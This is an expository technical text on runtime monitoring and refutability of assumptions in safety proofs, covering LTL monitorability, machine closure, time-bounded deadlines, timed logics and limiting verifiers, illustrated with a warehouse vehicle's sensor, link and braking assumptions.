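Bauer and colleagues tried the construction on realistic formulas from a survey by Dwyer and colleagues of specifications for concurrent and reactive systems. The survey's collection contained 447 specifications, of which 108 were labelled as linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of G, F and U. Removing incomplete or wrongly labelled entries left 97 formulas.

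For 43 of the 97 formulas, or 44%, the monitor was a single undecided state, like that of GF fresh. A typical unmonitorable requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer. The other 54 formulas were monitorable, and each of their monitors had fewer states than the two Büchi automata from which the program built it, so the double exponential growth did not appear.

These formulas were not assumptions from safety proofs, so 44% is only a rough guide to what an engineer would find in a list of such assumptions. The figure also understates the difficulty for safety proofs, because formulas like F ack count as successes even though their monitors never raise an alarm. So the share of refutable formulas could be well below 56%.

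### What extra truth values add

Mascle, Neider and colleagues repeated the test in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) and again found that 43 of the 97 formulas were not monitorable. When they interpreted the same formulas in robust LTL, a version of the logic with five truth values, all 97 were monitorable.

Robust LTL distinguishes degrees of failure. For "the link is always up", it uses four statements, each weaker than the one before, and the truth value records how many of them hold. The monitor gives a separate verdict on each. The table shows these verdicts after the link has been up for a while and then dropped.

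| Statement | Formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The link is always up | G link-up | violated |
| From some moment on, it is always up | FG link-up | undecided |
| It is up again and again, forever | GF link-up | undecided |
| It is up at least once | F link-up | satisfied |

An ordinary monitor of G link-up would report only the violation. The robust monitor also reports that the link worked at some point, which distinguishes a link that dropped from one that never came up. But it can never add to this report, because no finite trace can show whether the two middle statements are true.

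The gain is even smaller for GF fresh, because the first three statements are equivalent to GF fresh itself and the fourth is F fresh. Mascle and colleagues note that, for a formula of this form, the monitor can only detect whether the event has happened at least once. A sensor that delivers one fresh reading and then repeats it forever therefore gets the same report as a healthy sensor.

The 100% success rate therefore reflects a weaker criterion, which counts a formula as monitorable if a verdict on at least one of the four statements always remains possible. The criterion also has odd consequences. Mascle and colleagues give a formula that is true on every trace, and so trivially monitorable in ordinary LTL, but whose robust version is not monitorable. The negation of a robustly monitorable formula can also be unmonitorable.

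The robust monitors were small, with at most eight states each, and in 76 of the 97 cases the robust monitor could give more distinct reports than the ordinary one. This extra information helps diagnose a fault after an alarm, but it doesn't make an assumption such as GF fresh refutable.

### Monitors that give up

Some unmonitorable assumptions have parts that a monitor can still check. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) keeps the ordinary monitor and adds a fourth verdict, "give up", for undecided states that cannot lead to any other verdict. A program can then stop the monitor and free its memory and computing time. For GF fresh, the monitor would give up before the first observation.

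The main example is a rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. The property requires low radiation readings until the rover measures high or medium radiation. After a high reading, the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone. After a medium reading, it must inspect tanks infinitely often. The monitor reports a violation if anything other than a low reading comes before the first high or medium reading. If the rover measures medium radiation, the monitor stops without a verdict.

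After a high reading, the verdict stays "undecided" until the rover moves to the decontamination zone, and then becomes "satisfied". The monitor keeps running because "satisfied" is still reachable, but it can no longer raise an alarm, even if the rover stays in high radiation forever.

For an assumption in a safety proof, it is more useful to flag every state from which the monitor can never reach "violated". Bauer and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by d'Amorim and Roşu to do this, using the term "never-violate state". They object that it doesn't separate satisfied properties from hopeless cases, but an engineer can avoid this by keeping the ordinary verdicts and adding the flag to the undecided states. The rover's monitor would then show the flag after a high reading, and the monitor of F ack would show it from the start.

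## "Eventually" assumptions in a safety proof and their time-bounded replacements

The vehicle's safety proof assumes that fresh readings will keep coming (GF fresh), that the link will eventually stay up (FG link-up), and that the acknowledgement will eventually arrive (F ack). No finite record can refute any of these three assumptions. The safety claim is that the vehicle never touches an obstacle. A collision happens at a definite step, so assuming that something good will happen at some unspecified time does little to rule one out. An "eventually" assumption either adds nothing to a safety claim or rules out certain finite prefixes, and in the second case a refutable assumption can replace it.

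### What a safety claim uses

Let M be the set of traces that the model allows, A the set of traces that satisfy the assumption, and S the set that satisfy the safety claim. The proof establishes that every trace in both M and A is also in S:

M ∩ A ⊆ S.

Write cl for the closure. A trace belongs to the closure of a property exactly when each of its prefixes has some continuation with that property. Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties* defines closure this way and states two facts about it. Every property lies inside its closure, and if one property lies inside another, then its closure lies inside the other's closure. So cl(M ∩ A) lies inside cl(S). Since S is a safety property, it equals its own closure, and therefore

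M ∩ A ⊆ cl(M ∩ A) ⊆ S.

The claim thus holds even on a trace that violates A, as long as every prefix of that trace has a continuation that satisfies both M and A.

Suppose the vehicle hits an obstacle at step 900. No continuation of those 900 steps satisfies S, so none lies in M ∩ A. The trace therefore refutes the model and the assumption taken together by the time of the collision, if not earlier, though it may not show which of them is false. This presumes that the trace records every quantity used in M and A.

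The derivation also shows that the assumption A is unnecessary if every prefix of every trace in M has a continuation in M ∩ A. In that case M lies inside cl(M ∩ A), and so inside S, which means the safety claim follows from the model alone.

In a model where any reading may be fresh or stale regardless of what came before, assuming GF fresh (fresh readings occur infinitely often) cannot rule out any collision the model otherwise allows, because every prefix can continue with fresh readings forever. The model does allow collisions. For example, a vehicle 1.5 m from an obstacle, driving at 2 m/s on an old reading that shows a clear floor, covers 1.6 m in eight steps and crashes. If fresh readings resume after the crash and continue forever, the trace satisfies GF fresh. A proof that derives "no collisions" from GF fresh in this model must therefore contain a mistake.

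Even if observation can refute an assumption, the refutation may come too late to warn the engineer of harm. If the proof assumes that no forklift ever drives into the standing vehicle, only a collision can refute that assumption. A weak braking step may first show up on an empty stretch of floor, weeks before it matters, or half a metre from a pallet.

### Machine closure

The condition for removing an assumption comes from work on specifying programs. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) describes a system by a state machine, which gives its safety requirements, and a supplementary property, which gives its liveness requirements. The pair is machine closed if every finite behaviour that the state machine permits has an infinite continuation satisfying both parts. *Fairness and Hyperfairness* expresses this as an equation, which in the notation used here is M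 = cl(M ∩ A), where M is a safety property.

A model M need not be a safety property. For the general case, *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* calls A a relative liveness property of M if every prefix of a trace in M can be extended to a trace in M ∩ A. If M contains all traces, this is ordinary liveness. The paper proves that the condition is decidable when finite automata describe both M and A, so a program can test whether an assumption is superfluous.

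If the test fails, M permits some prefix that has no continuation in M ∩ A. The claim that this prefix never occurs is then a safety claim that depends on A.

Program designers want machine closure because they often assume fairness, for example that a scheduler eventually gives every waiting process a turn. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) describes such assumptions as meant to rule out some infinite runs while leaving the finite partial runs unchanged, and it discards any notion of fairness that fails to do this. Krzysztof Apt, Nissim Francez and Shmuel Katz called this condition feasibility. According to *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View*, they considered it necessary to keep a scheduler from "painting itself into a corner", that is, obeying every safety rule and still reaching a state in which it can no longer be fair.

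Weak fairness requires that a task which stays available eventually runs. Strong fairness requires the same of a task that keeps becoming available, even if it doesn't stay available. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* gives an algorithm that extends any finite path to a fair one, provided that at most countably many tasks are available in each state. An engineer can therefore usually remove scheduling assumptions from the proof of a safety claim. In Lamport's buffer example from 1977, for instance, the safety proof held even if one process got every turn.

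Several "eventually" assumptions need to be tested together. Any prefix of a trace can be continued so that the link eventually stays up forever, or so that it eventually stays down forever, but no trace does both. A proof that assumed both would apply to no traces.

### When "eventually" hides a deadline

Suppose the model contains a fire door that locks for good unless someone opens it by step 5, and the proof assumes that the door eventually opens (F open). On its own, F open has no bad prefix. But in the model, a door that is still shut after step 5 never opens, so F open implies that the door opens by step 5. The engineer can then prove the safety claim "the door never locks", and this proof would fail if F open were removed.

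If the door has stayed shut for five steps, the model and the assumption cannot both be true, but the record does not refute either one alone. If the door opens at step 9, the model was wrong about the lock, and if it never opens, the assumption was wrong.

*Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View* calls it an anomaly that a liveness property, which should constrain only infinite behaviour, can implicitly rule out finite behaviours. *Machine Closure* (2020) describes the problem as a region of dead ends that a system can enter while satisfying its safety property. The implicit restriction need not be a deadline. For example, if the model includes an aisle with no way out, "the vehicle eventually reaches the dock" implies that the vehicle never enters that aisle.

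Lamport gives an extreme case in *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a message to a discussion group. A variable x starts at 1 or 2, and each change doubles it. The liveness property is that x eventually equals 17. Since x goes from 16 to 32, no trace satisfies both the doubling rule and the liveness property. M ∩ A is therefore empty, and every safety claim follows, including false ones. Anyone who adds an "eventually" assumption should at least check that the model can satisfy it.

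Lamport also notes that any property can be written as a machine-closed pair. Writing M ∩ A this way gives a general repair, because it separates the safety part, cl(M ∩ A), from an "eventually" part that the safety claim doesn't need. The safety part is refutable and still implies S, so a safety claim about all traces never requires an assumption that finite records cannot refute. In the door example, the engineer would replace F open with "the door opens by step 5".

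For finite-state models, a program can compute cl(M ∩ A) by applying the marking step from the monitor construction to an automaton for M ∩ A. For models with continuous motion, the engineer usually has to work out the deadline by hand.

### Safety and fairness assumptions in synthesis

Research on synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from its specification, also leads to this division. Some specifications cannot be met because the environment can always force a violation. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) compute assumptions about the environment that make such a specification achievable. They treat the problem as a game on a graph in which the system chooses outputs and the environment chooses inputs.

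Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm first finds all states from which the two players could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated. It then forbids every environment move that leaves this set. This is a safety assumption, since a single forbidden move violates it. They prove that the assumption is enough for the safety part of the specification, and so for the whole specification if it is a safety property. Given the game graph, the computation takes polynomial time.

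Only a specification with a liveness part may need more, in which case the algorithm adds fairness assumptions about the remaining moves. Under such an assumption, if the environment has infinitely many opportunities to make a certain move, it makes that move infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of such moves is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. When the goal is to reach certain states infinitely often, a polynomial-time procedure finds a sufficient set from which no move can be dropped.

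One example comes from hardware design. A controller must eventually grant every request, in the next step or later, but it must not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. If the environment sends cancel at every step, the controller cannot meet both requirements. Assuming that cancel is never sent would solve the problem, but so would the much weaker assumption that cancel is off infinitely often.

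The weaker assumption helps only because the specification requires a grant "eventually", with no deadline. The prohibition on grants is a safety property, and a controller that never grants anything satisfies it without any assumption. If the specification required a grant within three steps, the fairness assumption would be useless, because the environment could cancel throughout those steps and then stop for good. The assumption about cancel signals would need a time limit as well.

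Chatterjee and colleagues also require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does, because otherwise the system could meet its specification by making the assumption false. The same check is useful in a safety proof. If the vehicle's controller can switch off the distance sensor, "fresh readings keep coming" is partly an assumption about the controller, and the engineer should prove that part.

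The closure argument applies to claims about every trace. "The probability of a collision during a shift is below one in a million" is not a set of traces, so it has no closure in this sense. The message-loss assumption, for instance, permits every finite run of losses, but it limits the probability of losing the next five messages to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A proof about probabilities may therefore need an assumption that a proof about every trace could drop.

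### Replacing "eventually" by "within k steps"

Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) says that liveness, the guarantee that something eventually happens, is not very useful because people care about getting a result within, say, two seconds. That deadline is a safety property, since two seconds without a result violates it. Lampson adds that a liveness proof often works by counting steps or loop iterations, so it already contains a time bound that an engineer can start from when setting a deadline.

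The distances determine the vehicle's deadline. Suppose a stationary obstacle is 1.5 m away at the first step at which a reading could show it. If the vehicle slows evenly at 3 m/s² (0.3 m/s per step), it needs v²/2b = 4/6 ≈ 0.67 m to stop. That leaves 0.83 m for driving on old information, enough for four steps at 0.20 m per step.

If the first four readings are stale and the fifth is fresh, the vehicle begins to brake with 0.70 m left and stops about 3 cm short of the obstacle. If the fifth is stale too and the vehicle drives on, it has only 0.50 m left at the next step, which is too little. The proof therefore needs this assumption:

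G (a fresh reading arrives now or within the next 4 steps).

This assumption can be refuted, since five stale readings in a row form a bad prefix. The monitor is a counter with six states, one for each number of consecutive stale readings from zero to four and one for "violated". When the fifth stale reading arrives, the vehicle still has at least 0.70 m left, so an alarm that triggers full braking at once prevents the collision. The refutation comes before the harm here because the engineer derived the deadline from the stopping distance.

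The 3 cm margin is thin, and the four-step figure depends on how the vehicle brakes. The original proof's more cautious stopping distance of 0.77 m allows three stale readings, and the 0.97 m distance, which includes the braking delay, allows two.

The five-step deadline is a stronger assumption than GF fresh. Every trace with a fresh reading at least every five steps also has infinitely many fresh readings, so anything correctly proved from GF fresh still holds under the deadline. But a sensor that pauses for half a second once an hour satisfies GF fresh and violates the deadline. The deadline is checkable, but a proof that assumes it doesn't cover situations in which only GF fresh holds.

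F ack is just as easy to convert to "an acknowledgement arrives within 50 steps", which the record will confirm or refute within five seconds. FG link-up is harder to convert because it has no single natural deadline. "The link is up from step 600 on" implies FG link-up but is probably too strict for a warehouse. "The link is never down for more than ten steps in a row" is more realistic, but it doesn't imply FG link-up, so the engineer would have to redo the part of the proof that used FG link-up.

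### Choosing k

A smaller k requires less clear floor but causes more alarms. The required clearance is 0.67 m plus 0.20 m for each permitted stale reading. Suppose each reading is stale with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps, so the expected number of stale runs longer than k is about 288,000 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ⁺¹.

| Permitted stale readings in a row (k) | Clearance needed | Expected alarms per shift |
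|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 m | about 26,000 |
| 2 | 1.07 m | about 260 |
| 4 | 1.47 m | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.87 m | 0.026, or one in 39 shifts |

Under these conditions, another 40 cm of clearance makes alarms a hundred times rarer. Real sensors are unlikely to meet these conditions. Dirt on the lens or a crashed driver produces stale readings in long bursts, and then raising k from four to six hardly changes the number of alarms.

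These alarms are correct even though most will occur when no obstacle is near, because each one means that the assumption failed and the proof did not cover the vehicle at that moment. Raising k would make the alarms less frequent, but with a detection distance of 1.5 m, any k above four leaves the safety claim unproved. For example, if an engineer set k to the longest gap in last month's log and that gap was nine steps, the proof would need 2.47 m of clearance.

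Driving more slowly relaxes the limit without requiring a better sensor. At half speed, 1 m/s, the stopping distance falls to 0.17 m and each step covers 0.10 m, so the vehicle can tolerate 13 stale readings in a row. An assumption with two deadlines, four steps at full speed and 13 at half speed, would let the vehicle slow down during a gap in fresh readings instead of stopping.

### A deadline needs a clock

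The vehicle's trace has one observation every 0.1 s, so it always reaches step 50. Many logs instead record time-stamped events, and with such logs a deadline can be impossible to refute.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* describes a trace whose events occur at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16 of a time unit, and so on, with time stamps that keep rising but never reach 1. Suppose the proof assumes that an acknowledgement arrives within one time unit, and none of these events is an acknowledgement. The trace violates the assumption, but no prefix is bad, because after each one there is still time for an acknowledgement. According to *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), Abadi and Lamport coined the name "Zeno" for behaviours in which time fails to advance, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes.

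No real machine produces such a trace, and *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* excludes it by requiring time stamps to grow without bound. But this requirement is an "eventually" assumption too. Lampson classes a ticking clock as a liveness condition, and "the clock ticks again and again" has the same form as GF fresh. Henzinger and Sarac (2020) study properties that are safe relative to an assumption in *Monitorability under assumptions*, and a deadline is safe relative to the assumption that the clock keeps ticking.

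Replacing "eventually" with a deadline thus makes the assumption about the sensor refutable, but adds an unrefutable assumption about the clock. This is usually an improvement, because sensors can fail even though time keeps passing. But the monitor relies on a computer's physical clock, and the computer can fail too. If it freezes after the third stale reading, the counter never reaches five and no alarm sounds.

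A monitor also has to detect when nothing happens. In Bollig's example, either an error event occurs before time 1 or the first observable event comes after time 100. Silence up to time 1 already proves that no error has occurred, but a monitor that changes state only when it reads an event cannot reach this verdict until after time 100. Bollig concludes that a real-time monitor may need timeouts.

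*Time for Timed Monitorability* therefore defines verdicts for a record together with the current time. One of its examples requires an event a within 10 time units and no event b during the first 20. If a occurs at time 3 and an event other than a or b occurs at time 7, the verdict at time 7 is "undecided". If no further event arrives, the verdict at time 22 is "satisfied".

Some timing rules can be checked without a timeout. The same paper mentions the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. A switch after three seconds is an event that refutes the rule by itself. A missed deadline, by contrast, leaves no event in the log, so detecting it requires a timer.

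### What is known about timed assumptions

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* gives a rule for metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to operators such as F and U. The engineer first rewrites the formula so that U is its only temporal operator. F p becomes "true U p", and G p becomes "not (true U not p)". The engineer can then ignore any U that has an upper time limit or refers only to the next event. The rule's result depends on how many negations each remaining U is under.

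- If every remaining U stands under an odd number of negations, some monitor detects every violation.
- If every remaining U stands under an even number, some monitor detects every satisfaction.
- If no U remains, some monitor detects both.

It makes no difference how deeply the operators are nested. The table applies the rule to three requirements.

| Requirement | Operators without a time limit | What a monitor can always detect |
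|---|---|---|
| An acknowledgement arrives within 5 s | None | Violations and satisfactions |
| Every request gets an answer within 5 s | G (one negation) | Violations |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | G (one negation) and F (two negations) | Neither |

The rule is a sufficient condition, so it may miss some monitorable MTL formulas. But for the last row, the paper shows directly that no monitor can detect all violations or all satisfactions.

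A formula can contain a deadline and still be violated in ways that monitoring can't detect. One of the paper's examples has this form: whenever the vehicle leaves the dock, it makes a delivery two to five minutes later and then eventually leaves the dock again. A six-minute delivery triggers an alarm, but if the vehicle delivers on time and never leaves the dock again, no finite record can show the violation. The paper points out that the formula still counts as monitorable in Pnueli and Zaks's sense. Someone converting a list of assumptions has to put a time limit on every "eventually" that matters to the proof, including those inside other conditions.

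A monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory if the time window starts at zero. For "an answer within 5 s", it stores only the time of the oldest unanswered request, since one answer settles all the requests before it. For "an answer between 2 and 5 s later", an answer settles only the requests that are at least two seconds old, so the monitor must also store the time of each newer one. Without a limit on how many requests can arrive in those two seconds, no fixed amount of memory is enough.

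If the engineer gives the assumption as an automaton with clocks, a program cannot always determine whether the assumption is monitorable. The problem is undecidable for timed Büchi automata in general, but *Time for Timed Monitorability* proves that it is decidable for deterministic timed Muller automata, which have at most one possible move for each event at each moment. For these automata, a program can also compute the shortest time before a definite verdict is possible. For example, the vehicle's monitor cannot raise an alarm until half a second after a fresh reading.

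A deadline can also be written as a condition on the present and past. Bollig proves that "always ψ" is monitorable whenever ψ refers only to the present and the past, and constructs a deterministic monitor for it. Some formulas that refer to the future, such as GF fresh, are not monitorable, and Bollig leaves open whether a program can decide monitorability for every formula. Rewritten to refer only to the present and past, the vehicle's assumption becomes that at every step from the fifth on, at least one of the last five readings was fresh. This version is refutable because the log up to any step shows whether the condition holds there.

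## Assumptions that can be checked only in the limit

Besides safety, a proof about the vehicle may claim something like "every load eventually reaches the dock", which can require an assumption with no deadline. If the radio may drop out any number of times before it stays connected, the engineer can't replace "from some moment on" with a number, so FG link-up has to stay on the list as it is. No finite record can refute or confirm the assumption, but a monitor can still track it if the engineer accepts verdicts that may change.

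### Methods that settle on the truth

*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) defines a method as a rule that assigns a conclusion to every possible record. A verifier of a hypothesis never reaches a false conclusion, and it settles on the hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis is true. A limiting verifier has to meet only the second condition. If the hypothesis is true, a limiting verifier may be wrong any finite number of times, but from some step on it always concludes that the hypothesis holds. The record does not show when that step has been reached. If the hypothesis is false, the limiting verifier must not settle on it, but may switch back and forth forever.

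Two theorems describe what such methods can achieve with exact observations. A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is open, so "verifiable" here means "confirmable". A hypothesis is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of locally closed sets, each of which is the intersection of an open set and a closed set. In a metrizable space, one whose open sets come from a distance, this simplifies to a countable union of closed sets. This applies to traces because the distance 2⁻ⁿ yields the right open sets, as Amjad and colleagues prove. Genin and Kelly credit the theorems to a 2009 manuscript by de Brecht and Yamamoto, a 2015 paper by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, and their own 2015 paper.

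Closed sets are the refutable properties. An assumption is therefore verifiable in the limit if it amounts to "at least one statement on this list is true", where a finite record can refute each false statement on the list. That suggests a procedure, which is a simplified form of the one in Genin and Kelly's proof:

1. Take as the candidate the first statement on the list that the record has not refuted.
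2. Give the verdict "fails" at any step that refutes the candidate, and move on to the next unrefuted statement.
3. Give the verdict "holds" at every other step.

If the assumption is true, the procedure eventually reaches a true candidate statement and stays there. If it is false, every candidate is eventually refuted, so the procedure keeps returning to "fails".

### The link and the sensor

For FG link-up, the list is "the link is up from step 1 on", "the link is up from step 2 on", and so on. Every drop refutes the current candidate, so the procedure gives the verdict "holds" whenever the link is up. The verdict settles on "holds" exactly when FG link-up is true.

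The same rule applied to GF fresh gives "holds" when the current reading is fresh and "fails" otherwise. The verdict settles on "fails" exactly when fresh readings stop for good, that is, when GF fresh is false. An assumption is refutable in the limit if its negation is verifiable in the limit, as is the case for GF fresh. The table shows the verdicts of both rules over ten steps.

| Step | Link | Verdict on FG link-up | Reading | Verdict on GF fresh |
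|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | holds | fresh | holds |
| 2 | up | holds | stale | fails |
| 3 | down | fails | fresh | holds |
| 4 | up | holds | fresh | holds |
| 5 | down | fails | stale | fails |
| 6 | down | fails | stale | fails |
| 7 | up | holds | fresh | holds |
| 8 | up | holds | stale | fails |
| 9 | up | holds | stale | fails |
| 10 | up | holds | stale | fails |

The verdict on the link changes four times and the verdict on the sensor five times. If step 10 repeated forever, both final verdicts would be correct, but one drop or one fresh reading at step 11 would overturn them.

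No method can verify GF fresh in the limit. Suppose someone proposes one, and an opponent chooses the readings. The opponent sends fresh readings until the method's verdict is "holds". The method must eventually reach that verdict, because endless fresh readings would make the assumption true. The opponent then sends stale readings until the method withdraws "holds", which it must eventually do, because endless stale readings would make the assumption false. Repeating these two phases forever produces a trace with infinitely many fresh readings, so GF fresh is true, but the method withdraws "holds" infinitely often and never settles on it. FG link-up is not refutable in the limit, because its negation, "the link is down again and again", has the same form as GF fresh.

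### Combinations

The conjunction of GF fresh and FG link-up is neither verifiable nor refutable in the limit. On traces where the link never drops, the conjunction is true exactly when GF fresh is. A method that verified the conjunction in the limit would therefore also verify GF fresh on those traces, which the opponent's argument rules out. On traces where every reading is fresh, a method that refuted the conjunction in the limit would also refute FG link-up in the limit, which is impossible too.

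The engineer can still run the two rules side by side. The conjunction is true exactly when the link verdict settles on "holds" and the sensor verdict returns to "holds" infinitely often. Any assumption written with G, F and U can be split up this way, by a theorem that *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) uses to translate such formulas into another logic. Every such formula is equivalent to a combination of recurrence and persistence formulas, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A recurrence formula requires that infinitely many prefixes of the trace pass some test, and a persistence formula requires that all but finitely many do. A program can apply the test to the record so far and display the result as the current verdict. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original.

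For "every request eventually gets an answer", for example, the test is whether any request is still open. However, a formula's outermost operators don't reliably indicate its class. Weinhuber and colleagues point out that FG(F a) begins like a persistence formula but is equivalent to GF a.

### When the number of changes has a limit

For some assumptions, the verdict needs to change only a few times. The verdict on the braking assumption can start at "holds" and change once, to "fails", at the first weak braking step. The verdict on "the vehicle never leaves its aisle, or a supervisor eventually signs the trip off" changes to "fails" if the vehicle leaves the aisle without a sign-off, and permanently back to "holds" if the sign-off comes later.

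*Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) bounds how many times a monitor must change its verdict. Suppose an assumption joins k clauses by "and", where each clause has the form "a refutable property or a confirmable one". A monitor whose verdict starts at "holds" then needs to change it at most 2k times to settle on the truth, and only assumptions of this form allow that bound. An operator who has counted 2k changes knows that the verdict is final. FG link-up and GF fresh have no such bound, because a link that has dropped a thousand times can drop again.

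Genin and Kelly's third theorem covers methods that must settle on the right answer, whichever it is. For a yes-or-no question, such a method exists exactly when both the assumption and its negation are verifiable in the limit. For FG link-up and GF fresh, only one of the two is verifiable in the limit, so no such method exists for either.

### Long-run averages

Suppose the engineer's claim about deliveries relies on the assumption that the long-run share of lost messages is at most 0.1. The message-loss assumption instead limits the probability of losing the next message. The long-run share is a property of the trace itself, but no finite record can refute the 0.1 limit. If the first 1,000 messages are all lost, 9,000 deliveries in a row bring the share down to 0.1, and further deliveries bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A million deliveries without a loss wouldn't prove that the limit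 holds either, because the network could lose every message after that.

The wording is also ambiguous, because the share need not approach any single number. If the network loses 1 message, delivers 9, loses 90, delivers 900 and continues in this way, the share swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever, and the assumption can be read in at least three ways.

| Reading | Verifiable in the limit? | Refutable in the limit? |
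|---|---|---|
| From some message on, the share stays below some fixed figure under 0.1 | Yes | No |
| For every margin, however small, the share is at most 0.1 plus that margin again and again | No | Yes |
| For every margin, however small, the share eventually stays at or below 0.1 plus that margin | No | No |

The two "yes" entries follow from a classification in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2024), which studies games where a player tries to keep a long-run average above a threshold. The paper ranks such goals by how many countable unions and intersections are needed to build them from open and closed sets. In this ranking, the first reading is a countable union of closed sets and the second is a countable intersection of open sets. The paper places every variant of the long-run average on the second or third level.

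The "no" entries follow from the opponent's argument. The third reading is probably what most people mean by "at most 0.1". To defeat a method that would verify it in the limit, the opponent loses messages at a steady rate of 0.11 until the method withdraws "holds", then at 0.101, then at 0.1001, and so on, making each stretch longer than the last. The share approaches 0.1, so the assumption is true, but the method never settles. To defeat a method that would refute it in the limit, the opponent delivers everything until the method withdraws "fails", then loses messages until the share reaches one half, and repeats.

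The list procedure works for the first reading. Let statement k be "from message k on, the share lost so far is never above 0.1 − 1/k", and suppose that only messages 1 and 25 get lost. The verdict is "fails" up to message 19. At message 20 the share is 1/20, exactly the limit in statement 20, so the verdict becomes "holds". The loss of message 25 raises the share to 0.08, and the verdict returns to "fails" until message 30, when it changes for the third and last time, to "holds". The simpler rule "the verdict is 'holds' while the share is below 0.1" would wrongly settle on "holds" for a share that rises towards 0.1 without reaching it, since such a share eventually exceeds every fixed figure below 0.1.

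If the engineer can accept a stricter assumption, they can assume that at most 100 of any 1,000 consecutive messages get lost. This assumption can be refuted by watching the system run, and it implies every reading except the first.

### What a monitor can report about a value

For a quantity such as an average, a monitor could report a range instead of a verdict. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, study functions that assign a value to every trace. They imagine a "ghost monitor" that tracks the values the complete trace could still have. A function is safe if every false claim that "the value is at least v" can be refuted from a finite record, and co-safe if the same holds for "the value is at most v".

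The longest run of stale readings is co-safe. After a run of three, the ghost monitor has ruled out zero, one and two, and the lower end of its range of possible values can only rise. By contrast, a server's average response time is live and co-live, the quantitative counterparts of "never refutable" and "never confirmable". Every number from zero to infinity stays in the range after every record, so the range never shrinks.

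A monitor can still display the running average. Henzinger and Saraç define a trace's average response time as a limit of these running averages, so the display approaches the right value for the same reason that a limiting verdict does. The displayed average can rise or fall at any time, whereas a display of the longest response time never falls. They report that monitoring the average takes three counters and a division, while monitoring the longest response time takes two counters.

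Many practical measures combine a bound with an average. Henzinger and colleagues consider a function whose value is the average response time if no response takes longer than n, and 0 otherwise. Its safety closure, the smallest safe function that is nowhere below it, has the value n as long as every response is on time and 0 after the first late one. The monitor can therefore report "at most n" from the start and "exactly 0" after a late response, and neither report can later turn out wrong. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, on each trace, every function equals the minimum of its safety closure and a live function. As with properties, the closure gives every upper bound on the value that finite records can establish.

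A program can compute this closure when a finite automaton defines the function. According to *QuAK* (2024), which describes a software tool for such automata, the program finds the highest value still attainable from each state and writes it on all transitions into that state. The function is live if the closure has the top value on every trace. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) proves that deciding liveness is PSPACE-complete for long-run averages. No program can decide whether two averaging automata define the same function, but *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) notes that a program can decide whether a given averaging automaton is safe.

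Discounting makes values easier to approximate because it gives later steps almost no weight. In one of Henzinger and colleagues' examples, the value is 1 if a safety property is never violated and 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if the first violation comes at step n. After ten steps without a violation, the value must lie between 0.999 and 1, and a monitor with finitely many states can achieve any desired precision. But a vehicle whose brakes fail at step 11 still scores 0.9995, so this score can't replace an assumption about what happens later.

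### What a limiting verdict is worth at a finite time

There is a strong case that a limiting verdict doesn't help an operator who has to decide now whether to keep the vehicle running. The rule for FG link-up displays only whether the link is up, which an indicator lamp would also show. Convergence also doesn't constrain any particular verdict. A rule that gives "holds" for the first year whatever happens, and only then starts to follow the link, is also a limiting verifier. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) similarly criticizes definitions that accept revocable verdicts, because they count FG properties as monitorable while guaranteeing only that final verdicts are sound.

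The case in favour starts from Genin and Kelly's observation that the risk of error is unavoidable here. If an assumption is true but no finite record confirms it, any method that comes to accept it has to go beyond the record. The engineer will go beyond the record anyway when choosing a model for the next version of the proof, and the limit criterion separates good policies for revising the model from bad ones. For example, a policy of classifying the link as permanently unreliable after its tenth drop fails the criterion, because it would never correct that classification if the link dropped eleven times and then stayed up for good.

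The list procedure also provides a current candidate, which is more useful than its verdict. In the ten-step table, the final candidate is "the link is up from step 7 on". This assumption is refutable, so the engineer can put it into the proof, have a monitor raise an alarm at the next drop, and then replace it with a later one. If FG link-up is true, the engineer will need only finitely many replacements, though nobody will know which was the last. Only the alarm helps in deciding whether to stop the vehicle, because the limiting guarantee applies only to the sequence of revisions.

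The same approach works for the sensor, up to a point. The engineer could assume at most k stale readings in a row and raise k after every longer run. In the table, k rises to 1 at step 2, to 2 at step 6 and to 3 at step 10. These revisions end if and only if the length of the runs is bounded. GF fresh doesn't guarantee a bound, since ever longer runs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on also satisfy it. The safety claim also limits k to four, the number of stale readings in a row that the stopping distance allows at full speed. After a longer run, the engineer has to change the vehicle instead of raising k.

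## Monitoring one assumption while relying on another

Suppose the manufacturer of the vehicle's distance sensor guarantees that after five stale readings in a row, the sensor will never deliver a fresh one again. An engineer who trusts this rule can refute GF fresh, the assumption that fresh readings come infinitely often, after seeing five stale readings in a row, because every continuation that obeys the rule contains only stale readings. Without the rule, no finite record could refute GF fresh, so the refutation is valid only if the rule is true.

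### Verdicts under a background assumption

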